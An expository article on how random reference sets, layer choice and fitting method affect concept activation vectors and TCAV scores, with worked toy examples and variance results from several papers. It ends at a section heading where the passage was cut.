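# How the choice of random reference set and layer changes concept activation vectors and TCAV scores

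## How a concept score is computed and where the analyst's choices enter

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents a concept a person can name, such as "striped". Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) uses that direction to compute a score between 0 and 1. For stripes and zebras, the score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the vector and the score in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wanted people with little training in machine learning to be able to test a network someone else had trained, using any concept they could illustrate with examples. Their tests included image classifiers and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina.

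To compute a score, the analyst has to choose a set of examples to contrast with the concept and a layer of the network to examine. Both choices can change the score, even though neither is part of the concept. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes an analyst who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, with the same network and the same concept. A score of 0.7 suggests that the concept pushes the network towards the class, while 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. How seriously to take such a gap depends on which step of the procedure produced it.

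### Activations, logits and gradients

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, and an image classifier processes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular photograph are that layer's activations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019), a Cambridge master's thesis, studies the image classifier Inception v3. One of the last layers in this network produces a grid of 8 by 8 positions with 2,048 numbers at each, which TCAV flattens into a single row of 131,072 numbers. An early layer gives a row of 313,600. Each layer therefore represents a photograph as a point in a different space, with one dimension for each number in the row, and a CAV is a direction in one of these spaces.

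The network ends by computing one number per class, called a logit, and converting the logits into probabilities. If the other logits stay the same, a higher zebra logit means a higher probability for "zebra".

Choosing a layer $l$ splits the network into two functions. The first, $f_l$, maps an input $x$ to its activations $f_l(x)$, and the second, $h_{l,k}$, maps those activations to the logit for class $k$. TCAV uses the gradient of the second function, $\nabla h_{l,k}$. Each entry in this gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as one activation increases. If an entry is 0.3, raising its activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. Two zebra photographs generally have different gradients because the layers after $l$ are not linear, so the effect of a change depends on the starting activations.

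### From pictures of stripes to a score

The analyst first collects examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped cloth and striped walls for the concept "striped". The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its classes. The sets are often small. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to test whether "arms" matter for the class "dumbbell", and Martin used 50 striped textures.

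To find a direction for stripes, the analyst looks for what separates striped pictures from a reference set, usually photographs picked at random. The reference set is needed because striped pictures also share whatever most photographs share. Martin drew his reference sets from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A random photograph may happen to contain stripes, but he doesn't consider this a serious problem.

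Next the analyst runs both sets through the network up to layer $l$, records the activations, and fits a linear classifier to them. The classifier's boundary is flat (a hyperplane), with the concept examples mostly on one side and the reference examples mostly on the other. The CAV, $v_C^l$, is the vector perpendicular to that boundary (its normal vector), pointing towards the concept side. Analysts often hold some examples back and measure how well the boundary separates them, which gives the CAV accuracy. This check matters because fitting always yields a vector, whatever images are used. When Martin replaced the concept examples with a second random set, he still got CAVs, but they captured nothing meaningful, as expected when both sets are samples of the same population.

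With the vector in hand, the analyst turns to the class. For each zebra photograph, the concept sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon\,v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

The middle expression measures how fast the zebra logit changes when the photograph's activations shift a tiny distance along the CAV. The photograph itself stays the same. The expression on the right gives the same number by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adding up the products. The result is positive when the gradient and the CAV point less than 90 degrees apart.

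The TCAV score is then a count. If $X_k$ is the set of class inputs, here the zebra photographs,

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|} .$$

Martin ran both versions of the calculation on 150 zebra photographs at a late layer of Inception v3. In both, the sensitivity to "striped" was positive for 146 photographs, a score of 0.97 (the thesis prints 0.98). A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the class output for almost every input, and a score near 0 means that it lowers the output for almost every input.

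Each photograph casts one vote, and a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 3. Kim and colleagues chose the count because it is easy to read, and they note that a measure using the magnitudes is equally possible. The difference shows up in Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library. It uses 120 striped pictures, 50 zebras, and three neighbouring layers of GoogLeNet, an older relative of Inception v3. With one random reference set of 120 photographs the scores at the three layers are 1, 1 and 1. With a second random set they are 0.98, 1 and 0.98, so a single zebra has changed sides at each of two layers. At the middle layer the score stays at 1, while the accompanying figure based on magnitudes falls from 2.20 to 1.08. A score at its ceiling can therefore stay put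 while the quantity beneath it changes a good deal. (The tutorial replaces the plain gradient with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path to the input, so its numbers do not follow the formula above to the letter.)

### Three ways to fit the vector

Kim and colleagues ask only for a linear classifier, and analysts have settled on a few.

Logistic regression models the probability that an activation vector $w$ belongs to a concept example as $\sigma(\alpha+\beta\cdot w)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the actual labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large entries in $\beta$. The fitted vector $\beta$ is the CAV.

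A linear support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies, so the method is sensitive to individual pictures. When Martin removed the most influential point from a two-dimensional toy data set, the CAV's direction changed visibly.

The difference of means does without a boundary. It takes the average activations of the $n$ concept examples $x_i$ and subtracts the average activations of the $N$ reference examples $z_j$:

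$$v_C^l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_l(x_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_l(z_j).$$

Wenkmann and Garreau credit this version to Martin, who recommends it for consistent scores. It is also fast to compute because it needs two averages and no iterative search. They cite a measured average speed-up of about 46 times.

Many users rely on the software defaults. According to Martin, the original TCAV code fits a support vector machine by stochastic gradient descent and offers logistic regression as the alternative. Stochastic gradient descent improves the boundary in small steps, in a partly random order. Captum also fits its default classifier this way, and holds back 33% of the examples to measure CAV accuracy.

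Randomness in the search also makes CAVs vary, though the two studies differ on how much. Martin got surprisingly different CAVs from the same examples by changing only the random seed. When Wenkmann and Garreau changed the seed for a logistic regression on a small network for tabular data, their results barely changed. The size of the space probably explains part of the difference. Infinitely many boundaries can perfectly separate about a hundred photographs in 131,072 dimensions, and which one the search finds can depend on the path it takes. A small tabular network leaves much less room for such variation. Wenkmann and Garreau also find that the different methods lead to very similar CAVs.

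### A two-dimensional example

The difference-of-means method subtracts the mean activations of the reference examples from those of the concept examples, here pictures of stripes. In a layer with two activations, if the concept examples have mean (2, 1), the CAV is (2, 1) when the reference mean is (0, 0) and (2, −1) when it is (0, 2), even though the network and the pictures of stripes are the same. The table gives the gradients for five zebra photographs in this example.

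| Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity with CAV (2, 1) | Sensitivity with CAV (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −3 |
| (1, 3) | 5 | −1 |
| (0.4, 1) | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| **TCAV score** | **4/5 = 0.8** | **2/5 = 0.4** |

On the usual reading, the first analyst reports that stripes favour "zebra" and the second that they count slightly against it. (Kim and colleagues scale the CAV to length 1 first. That would divide every sensitivity here by √5 and leave both scores alone.)

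Suppose the first activation responds to stripes and the second to grass. The concept pictures contain a little grass, so their mean grass activation is 1. If the reference pictures contain no grass, the CAV points towards grass as well as stripes, but if they are full of grass, it points away from grass. The directional derivative changes sign only for the fourth and fifth zebras, whose logits depend more on grass than on stripes.

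The score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in two steps. With a reference mean of (0, *r*), the CAV is (2, 1 − *r*), the fourth zebra's sensitivity is 5 − 3*r*, and the fifth's is 1.8 − *r*. As *r* increases from 0, the score stays at 0.8 until *r* reaches about 1.67, then drops to 0.6, and drops again to 0.4 at *r* = 1.8. The score therefore halves over a change in *r* of less than 0.15. The fifth zebra at *r* = 2, with a sensitivity of only −0.2, is a borderline input, meaning that a small change in the CAV can change the sign of its sensitivity.

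### Noise and a changed question

The analyst chooses a reference set, a layer and a classifier. Reference sets can differ in size, in source (all of ImageNet, say, or only outdoor scenes) and in the particular random draw from that source. The layer determines which activations go into the CAV and which part of the network supplies the gradients. The classifier determines how the concept and reference activations become one vector.

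These choices affect a score in two ways, the first of which is sampling noise. Suppose the source has a true mean of (0, 2), as for the second analyst above. The mean of a small reference set will differ slightly from that. One draw might have mean (0, 1.7), which gives the CAV (2, −0.7) and a score of 0.6; the next might have mean (0, 2.1), which gives (2, −1.1) and a score of 0.4. The difference between these scores carries no information about the network, and averaging the scores over repeated draws reduces it.

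Drawing new reference sets from the same two sources will not remove the difference between the 0.8 from the source with mean (0, 0) and the 0.4 from the source with mean (0, 2). The first score measures how the zebra logit changes in the direction from ungrassy pictures to striped ones, and the second measures how it changes in the direction from grassy pictures to striped ones. Both scores can be correct. Kim and colleagues make use of this in relative CAVs, where the reference set consists of rival concepts. They contrast striped textures with a pool of dotted and meshed ones, so the score is about stripes relative to other patterns. That score can differ from one computed against random photographs, even though both are labeled "striped".

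With real images the noise can be large. In one comparison, Martin kept the 50 striped pictures, the class and the layer fixed, and separately varied which of the examples went into training and which 50 random ImageNet photographs served as the reference set. Changing the training examples made little difference, but changing the reference set changed the score dramatically, even though every set came from the same source. The comparison covers only one concept and one class, so it doesn't show how large the effect typically is. Kim and colleagues had foreseen the problem and advise repeating the fit with new random sets, typically 500 times, then testing whether the scores differ from 0.5.

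The size of the reference set mainly affects how much the CAV varies between random samples, because the mean of a larger sample is more stable. If the CAV is a difference of means, size has no other effect on it. If the CAV comes from a fitted classifier, a larger reference set can also shift it somewhat, because the reference examples then carry more weight relative to the concept examples and the penalty on large coefficients. Switching classifiers also slightly changes what the CAV measures, since each classifier has its own definition of the direction that separates two sets.

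Changing the layer alters more than any of these choices because it replaces the concept activations, the reference activations and the gradients all at once. CAVs from layers of different sizes also have different numbers of entries. Kim and colleagues found that "striped" affected the zebra scores at earlier layers of the networks they tested, while the link between a racial category and the class "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output. CAV accuracy was high at all layers for colours, but for objects it rose in the later layers. A low score for an object concept at an early layer may therefore mean that the activations there do not yet separate the concept from random pictures, rather than that the network ignores the concept.

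If an analyst fits one CAV at each of two layers and gets TCAV scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the difference may reflect both the change of layer and the random reference sets drawn for each fit. Martin repeated the fit five times for several pairs of class and concept at each of several layers, with a new reference set and a new training split each time, and the scores for a single pair at a single layer varied widely. A difference between layers is evidence of a layer effect only if it is clearly larger than the spread across repeated fits within each layer.

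## What theory says about redrawing the reference set

Averaging over many random reference sets reduces the noise in a TCAV score, but an analyst must still choose the size and number of sets. Wenkmann and Garreau work out how the noise depends on set size by keeping the $n$ concept examples fixed and letting the number of reference examples, $N$, grow without limit. This matches common practice, since a concept in Broden, a dataset of images labeled with concepts, has about 50 examples on average, while ImageNet can supply about a million reference photographs.

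### How fast the vector settles

Their main theorem is about the logistic-regression CAV. Write $x_i$ and $z_j$ for the activations of the concept and reference examples, and $p(w)=1/(1+e^{-(b+v\cdot w)})$ for the fitted probability of the concept, with intercept $b$ and vector $v$. The fit maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\big(1-p(z_j)\big)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2 ,$$

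where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on long vectors. The maximising vector, $v_N$, is the CAV.

At the maximum, the fitted probabilities of all $n+N$ examples add up to exactly $n$. With 50 striped pictures and a million reference pictures, the average probability is therefore about 0.00005. The intercept has to fall a long way to allow this, and at such low probabilities the logistic curve is practically an exponential. Wenkmann and Garreau use this to derive an equation for $v_\infty$, the vector that the fit approaches. Rearranged, it is

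$$v_\infty=\frac{n}{\lambda}\left(\bar x-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,e^{v_\infty\cdot Z}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{v_\infty\cdot Z}\big]}\right),$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean activation of the concept examples and $Z$ is the activation of a random reference example. The fraction is a weighted average of reference activations, with more weight on those that lie further along the CAV. So the limiting logistic CAV is also a difference of means, except that the reference examples most like the concept count for more. Under a heavy penalty $v_\infty$ is short, all the weights are close to 1, and the direction is nearly that of the plain difference-of-means CAV. The equation also shows what a larger $N$ cannot do. Outdoor scenes and the whole of ImageNet generally have different limits $v_\infty$, and adding pictures only brings each CAV closer to its own.

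The theorem describes how $v_N$ scatters around that limit:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N-v_\infty)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)\quad\text{in distribution.}$$

For large $N$, the CAVs from different reference sets are approximately normally distributed around $v_\infty$, with covariance of about $\Sigma/N$. The matrix $\Sigma$ depends on the concept mean, the penalty and the source of the reference examples, but not on $N$.

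The proof is standard. The slope of the objective is zero at the fitted vector $v_N$, so the distance from $v_N$ to $v_\infty$ is roughly the slope at $v_\infty$ divided by the curvature. The slope is a sum of contributions from $N$ independent reference examples, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution when suitably scaled. The intercept also varies between reference sets, by enough to shift $v_N$ noticeably, and Wenkmann and Garreau correct the curvature for this.

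They make four assumptions:

1. The reference activations surround the concept mean. In every direction from that mean, some fixed share of them lies at least some fixed distance away.
2. The intercept falls at the right speed, so that $N e^{b}$ approaches a finite constant.
3. The fitted vector approaches a fixed limit $v_\infty$.
4. Very large activations are rare enough for certain exponential averages to be finite.

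The condition on large activations is easily met for photographs, because pixel values are bounded and so the activations of an ordinary network are bounded too. The conditions on the intercept and the vector amount to assuming that the CAV converges. The theorem adds the speed of the convergence and the shape of the scatter.

The surrounding condition is the hardest one to believe in a large layer. Wenkmann and Garreau illustrate it for a small tabular network and say that it generally holds in practice. But the Inception v3 layer that Martin used has 131,072 dimensions, and his reference pool held 50,000 images. So few points all lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, and unless the concept mean lies there too, there is some direction from it in which no reference image lies. The penalty helps by keeping $v$ finite, where unpenalised regression would let it grow without bound. Even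 so, a theorem about $N$ going to infinity in a space of fixed dimension does not guarantee the same behaviour for 100 images in a layer this large.

The CAV variance, the sum of the variances of the vector's coordinates, falls as $1/N$ under one more condition, uniform integrability, which excludes rare reference sets with enormous deviations. Using ten times as many reference examples cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical distance from $v_\infty$ to about a third. The variance also depends on the vector's length. Doubling every coordinate quadruples the variance but doesn't change any TCAV score. So the $1/N$ law helps predict the effect of changing $N$ for one fitting method, but it is a poor way to rank methods whose vectors differ in length.

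For the difference-of-means CAV the law is exact. The concept mean is fixed, so all the variation comes from the mean of $N$ independent reference activations, and the CAV variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N},$$

where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of the reference activations and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up its diagonal. This holds at $N=10$ as well as at $N=10{,}000$, in a layer of any size, and the activations only need a finite variance.

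The result for the support vector machine is weaker. Wenkmann and Garreau analyse a fit that averages the loss over all $n+N$ examples. As $N$ grows with $n$ fixed, the concept examples' share of that average goes to zero, so the limiting objective in their theorem has no concept term. If the intercept is free, the zero vector, which has no direction, minimises this objective. Their theorem on concept activation regions, which are similar to CAVs but have curved boundaries, avoids the problem by giving the concept set and the reference set equal total weight. It bounds the variance by $2K^2/(\lambda^2N)$ at every $N$. With a straight boundary, the bound covers a class-weighted support vector machine without an intercept, where $K$ is the maximum length of an activation vector.

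### Why the score can lag behind the vector

The reference set affects the concept sensitivity of an input $x$ only through the CAV, since the gradient $g(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$ does not depend on it. For large $N$, the sensitivity is therefore approximately normal too, with mean $g(x)\cdot v_\infty$ and variance $g(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,g(x)/N$. The variance of the average sensitivity over a fixed set of class inputs would also fall as $1/N$.

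TCAV averages the signs of the directional derivatives rather than their values. In a plain-language summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wenkmann and Garreau warn that TCAV scores can stay unstable even as the CAV stabilizes, because a small change in the CAV can flip the sign for a borderline example.

For example, in the layer with two activations, one for stripes and one for grass, the concept examples have mean (2, 1) and the source of reference pictures has mean (0, 2). Suppose the reference pictures' grass activation is normally distributed with standard deviation 2 and their stripe activation is always 0. If the analyst draws $N$ reference pictures, the difference-of-means CAV is (2, −1) on average, and its second entry has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt N$. The table gives the probability, for a given $N$, that each of three zebra photographs has a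 positive sensitivity.

| Gradient | Limiting sensitivity | N = 25 | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −1 | 20% | 4.8% | 0.04% | below 0.01% |
| (0.4, 1) | −0.2 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | below 0.01% |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Using more reference pictures brings the sensitivity of the zebra photograph with gradient (1, 2) closer to zero, but its sign still varies from one reference set to the next, and it is positive half the time. If the class consists of just these three photographs, the TCAV score therefore keeps switching between 0 and 1/3, however many reference pictures the analyst uses.

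Wenkmann and Garreau use borderline inputs like this one to explain why, in many of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score levels off as $N$ grows. Write $B_i$ for the vote of input $i$, which is 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. With $m$ class inputs, the variance of the score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{TCAV})=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\operatorname{Cov}(B_i,B_j).$$

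They argue that the covariance between the votes of two borderline inputs does not shrink as the CAV improves, so these pairs come to dominate the sum. They offer this as an intuition for their observations, and it applies to inputs "on or near" the boundary.

For a fixed, finite set of class inputs, the variance of the score remains nonzero in the limit only if some inputs have a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero. If an input's limiting sensitivity is −0.2, its vote flips only when noise raises the sensitivity by more than 0.2. The noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so the probability of a flip goes to zero, and so do the variance of the vote and its covariance with every other vote. The same is true of a limiting sensitivity as close to zero as −0.000001, though it takes a much larger $N$.

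Inputs whose sensitivity is exactly zero at $v_\infty$ but keeps changing sign between runs should be rare in a real network, because the gradient has to be exactly perpendicular to $v_\infty$, which would be a coincidence for measured activations. A gradient can also be all zeros, for instance where a unit has switched off, but then the sensitivity is zero for every CAV. TCAV counts that input as not positive in every run, so the input adds no variance.

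However, near-zero sensitivities are enough to produce the plateau over any realistic range. If the gradient changes from (1, 2) to (1, 1.99), the limiting sensitivity becomes 0.01, and the analyst needs about 630,000 reference pictures before the vote is positive 98% of the time. Even for an input whose sensitivity is four times as large relative to the noise, the variance of the vote would fall only from 0.250 to 0.245 between $N=10$ and $N=300$, the range that Wenkmann and Garreau tested. A flat experimental curve therefore doesn't show whether the variance persists or falls very slowly.

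### A Gaussian model for one input

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, turn this into exact formulas for a single input. They model its sensitivity as an average of $N$ independent normal variables, each with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$S_N=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}X_j\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(\mu,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right).$$

For a difference-of-means CAV with fixed concept examples, the sensitivity is the average of $X_j=g(x)\cdot(\bar x-z_j)$ over the reference examples. The mean $\mu$ is the limiting sensitivity, and $\sigma$ measures how much the contribution of one reference picture varies. The zebra with gradient (0.4, 1) has $\mu=-0.2$ and $\sigma=2$, so its ratio $\mu/\sigma$ is −0.1. In practice, the individual contributions may not follow a bell curve, but their average approximately does when $N$ is reasonably large.

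Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$. The sensitivity is positive when the noise does not outweigh $\mu$, which happens with probability

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The vote in a single run is therefore a Bernoulli variable, which equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. As $N$ grows, $p$ rises towards 1 if $\mu$ is positive and falls towards 0 if $\mu$ is negative, so the variance approaches 0 in both cases. If $\mu=0$, then $p$ is 1/2 at every $N$ and the variance is always 1/4, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

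Now suppose the analyst divides the $N$ examples into $s$ sets of $n$ each, so that $N=sn$, and fits one CAV to each set. (From here on $n$ is the size of one of these smaller sets.) Each run casts a vote that is positive with probability

$$q=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma\sqrt s}\right).$$

The number of positive votes follows a binomial distribution. The multi-run score is that number divided by $s$, so it has mean $q$ and variance $q(1-q)/s$.

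The division by $s$ is the usual benefit of averaging. But each CAV now comes from fewer examples, so $q$ is closer to 1/2 than $p$ is whenever $\mu$ isn't zero. This changes the mean of the score as well as its variance. The average score moves towards 0.5 as the reference sets get smaller, even though the average difference-of-means CAV is the same at every $N$.

### Splitting 400 reference examples into four runs

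Take $N=400$ and $s=4$, so that the analyst can fit one CAV to 400 reference examples or four CAVs to 100 each.

The mirror image of the zebra with gradient (0.4, 1) has $\mu/\sigma=0.1$, so the single run has $\sqrt N\mu/\sigma=2$. Its score has mean $\Phi(2)=0.977$ and variance $0.977\times0.023=0.022$. Each of the four smaller runs has $\sqrt n\mu/\sigma=1$, so the multi-run score has mean $\Phi(1)=0.841$ and variance $0.841\times0.159/4=0.033$. Splitting makes this score noisier and moves its mean away from 1, the vote the sensitivity would get without noise.

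With $\mu=0$, the single-run and multi-run scores both have mean 0.5. The single-run score has variance 0.25 and the multi-run score has variance 0.0625, so splitting removes three quarters of the variance.

Between these cases, the two variances are equal at a ratio $\mu/\sigma$ of about 0.087. Four runs have the lower variance below that ratio, and a single run does above it. An analyst who cares about getting the sign right should switch to a single run at a lower ratio. If we treat the noise-free vote of 1 as the correct answer for a positive $\mu$, the mean squared error is the variance plus the squared distance of the mean from 1. The single run has the smaller error once the ratio exceeds about 0.055. At a ratio of 0.1, the error is 0.023 for the single run and 0.059 for the four runs.

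Wenkmann and Garreau nonetheless recommend several runs with modest reference sets for stable TCAV scores, and large reference sets when the analyst needs the vector itself. They assume that the variance of a single run stays roughly constant as $N$ changes, so averaging $s$ independent runs divides that variance by $s$. Schnoor and colleagues object that, with a fixed supply of examples, more runs mean smaller sets and noisier CAVs. In the model, the assumption holds exactly at $\mu=0$ and becomes less accurate as $\mu/\sigma$ grows. The recommendation therefore suits concepts with many borderline inputs better than concepts with a clear effect, but an analyst usually doesn't know in advance which kind a concept is.

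The conflict arises only because the total number of reference photographs is fixed. These photographs are plentiful, so an analyst with enough computing time can run four fits with 400 photographs each instead of 100. At a ratio of 0.1, the multi-run score then keeps its mean of 0.977, and its variance drops to about 0.006.

### Replacing the vote with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues propose a different remedy. They fit a single CAV to all $N$ examples and replace each input's yes-or-no vote with

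$$\Phi(\alpha S_N),\qquad \alpha>0 .$$

This is their smoothed score, α-TCAV. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1 and a strongly negative one as almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about 1/2. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steep the transition is. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV vote, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, every input's count approaches 1/2 whatever its sensitivity.

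The mean of the smoothed score follows from a short argument. Let $\xi$ be a standard normal variable independent of $S_N$. For a given $S_N$, the value $\Phi(\alpha S_N)$ is the probability that $\xi$ is smaller than $\alpha S_N$. Averaged over $S_N$, it is the overall probability that $\xi-\alpha S_N$ is negative. This difference is normal with mean $-\alpha\mu$ and variance $1+\alpha^2\sigma^2/N$, so

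$$\mathbb E\big[\Phi(\alpha S_N)\big]=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\mu}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2/N}}\right).$$

One useful setting, $\alpha^{*}$, reproduces the mean of the multi-run score. The expression in the large brackets then has to equal $\sqrt n\,\mu/\sigma$ for every $\mu$. Squaring both sides and using $N=sn$ gives $\alpha^2\sigma^2(1-1/s)=n$, and therefore

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}\qquad(s\ge2).$$

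At this setting, a single fit gives the same score on average as $s$ runs, and its variance is never larger than that of the multi-run score. For a neutral input, the ratio of the two variances is 2/3 with two runs and approaches $2/\pi\approx0.64$ as the number of runs grows.

The other setting, $\alpha^{\dagger}$, gives the score a meaning of its own. Suppose the analyst starts with no view about $\mu$, which Schnoor and colleagues express as a flat prior, and then observes $S_N$. By Bayes' theorem, $\mu$ is now normally distributed around $S_N$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The posterior probability of a positive effect is therefore $\Phi(S_N/e)$, where $e=\sigma/\sqrt N$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the sensitivity. This is the smoothed score with

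$$\alpha^{\dagger}=\frac1e=\frac{\sqrt N}{\sigma}.$$

A value of 0.9 means that, given this CAV and its noise, there is a 90% chance that the concept raises the class output for this input. This probability holds only for the source of reference examples the analyst used.

For 400 reference examples and $s=4$, $\alpha^{*}$ is about $11.5/\sigma$ and $\alpha^{\dagger}$ is $20/\sigma$. The formulas of Schnoor and colleagues give these means and variances for one input:

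| Score | Mean at μ/σ = 0.1 | Variance at μ/σ = 0.1 | Mean at μ = 0 | Variance at μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 400 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average of four runs of 100 | 0.841 | 0.033 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Smoothed, α* | 0.841 | 0.017 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| Smoothed, α† | 0.921 | 0.017 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At $\mu/\sigma=0.1$, the two smoothed scores have nearly the same variance, but the mean with $\alpha^{\dagger}$ is closer to 1. For a neutral input, the score varies less with $\alpha^{*}$. No single setting is best for every input, because a smaller $\alpha$ reduces the noise for neutral inputs by pulling every score towards 1/2, including the scores of inputs with a clear effect.

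Neither setting removes the noise from an exactly neutral input, however large $N$ is. Both grow in proportion to $\sqrt N$ when the number of runs is fixed, so the curve steepens as fast as the spread of the sensitivity shrinks. With $\alpha^{\dagger}$ and $\mu=0$, the score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every $N$, so one reference set in ten gives a neutral input a score above 0.9. This is a modest improvement on ordinary TCAV, which would give the input either 0 or 1. If the analyst keeps $\alpha$ fixed instead, the variance falls as $1/N$ and the score approaches $\Phi(\alpha\mu)$, but the size of the score then depends on a steepness that the analyst has to choose and justify.

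### One vector for the whole class

A TCAV score covers a whole class, and each input in the class has its own gradient, mean $\mu_i$ and noise. Splitting the reference examples moves each input's expected vote towards 1/2, but across the class these shifts can add up or cancel. Suppose 80% of the zebras have $\mu_i/\sigma_i=0.1$ and 20% have −0.1. Without noise the score would be 0.8. One run of 400 examples gives 0.79 on average, and four runs of 100 give 0.70. If half the zebras have each value, the shifts cancel and every method gives 0.5 on average.

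The noise from drawing a random reference set doesn't easily average out across the inputs in a run, because they all share one CAV. If a reference set happens to contain little grass, it shifts the CAV towards grass and changes the sensitivity of every zebra image whose gradient has a grass component. The number of images with positive sensitivity in a single run therefore doesn't follow the binomial distribution it would follow if each image had its own CAV.

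If the noise in the sensitivities of two neutral inputs has correlation $r$, a standard formula for normal variables gives a covariance of $\arcsin(r)/(2\pi)$ between their votes. For 50 neutral zebra photographs with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the variance of the TCAV score is 0.087, compared with 0.005 if the votes were independent. With 500 photographs it is still 0.084. Collecting more photographs of the class barely reduces the variance, because the remaining noise comes from the reference set.

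Even with shared noise, the variance of the TCAV score falls roughly as $1/N$ if the class is large and its limiting sensitivities are spread smoothly around zero. A CAV that differs from $v_\infty$ by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ then flips the sign of the sensitivity for a share of the inputs that is also proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. In a small class, the score changes in visible steps, and one or two inputs with limiting sensitivities near zero can keep the variance high over a long range of $N$.

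The class-level version of the smoothed score gives each input its own steepness. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for input $i$, $S_i$ its sensitivity, and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{CAV}}$ the covariance of the CAV over redrawn examples. Schnoor and colleagues compute

$$\tau_i^2=g_i^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{CAV}}\,g_i,\qquad t_i=\frac{S_i}{\tau_i},\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi(\kappa\,t_i).$$

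Here $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity of input $i$ due to the CAV alone, and $t_i$ is the number of these standard deviations between the sensitivity and zero. An input with a zero gradient gets 1/2. Setting $\kappa=1$ gives the average posterior probability of a positive effect, and $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$ matches the mean of the multi-run score. The spread of sensitivities across the class would be unsuitable in place of $\tau_i$ because it mixes noise in the CAV with real differences between photographs. Dividing by $\tau_i$ makes the length of the CAV irrelevant.

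Schnoor and colleagues prove that, with $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the smoothed class score has the same expectation as the multi-run score and no larger variance, even though all inputs in the class share one CAV. Suppose the $s$ small CAVs are independent and normal, and their average is the pooled CAV. Given the pooled CAV, each small CAV is scattered around it with covariance $(s-1)\Sigma_{\mathrm{CAV}}$, and the directional derivative for input $i$ along a small CAV is positive with probability $\Phi(t_i/\sqrt{s-1})$. The smoothed class score is therefore the expected multi-run score given the pooled CAV. The multi-run score also varies with the random scatter of the small CAVs.

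The proof fits the difference-of-means CAV well, because averaging CAVs from equal-sized sets gives exactly the CAV from all the examples pooled. CAVs from logistic regression and support vector machines lack this property, so the guarantee is at best approximate for them. The guarantee also requires the true $\Sigma_{\mathrm{CAV}}$, which an analyst has to estimate.

For the difference of means, the covariance is easy to estimate. It is the covariance of the reference activation vectors divided by their number, plus the covariance of the concept activation vectors divided by theirs. Computing $\tau_i^2$ doesn't require storing the full matrix, which has a row and a column for every activation in the layer. The analyst can take the dot product of $g_i$ with each activation vector, compute the variance of the dot products within each set, divide each variance by the size of its set, and add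 the two results.

Redrawing the reference set reveals only that set's share of the uncertainty. With 50 concept pictures and 5,000 reference pictures that vary equally along $g_i$, that share is about 1% of $\tau_i^2$. An analyst who redraws only the reference pictures will therefore see very stable scores, even though a different set of 50 concept pictures could change them.

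## What changes when the layer changes

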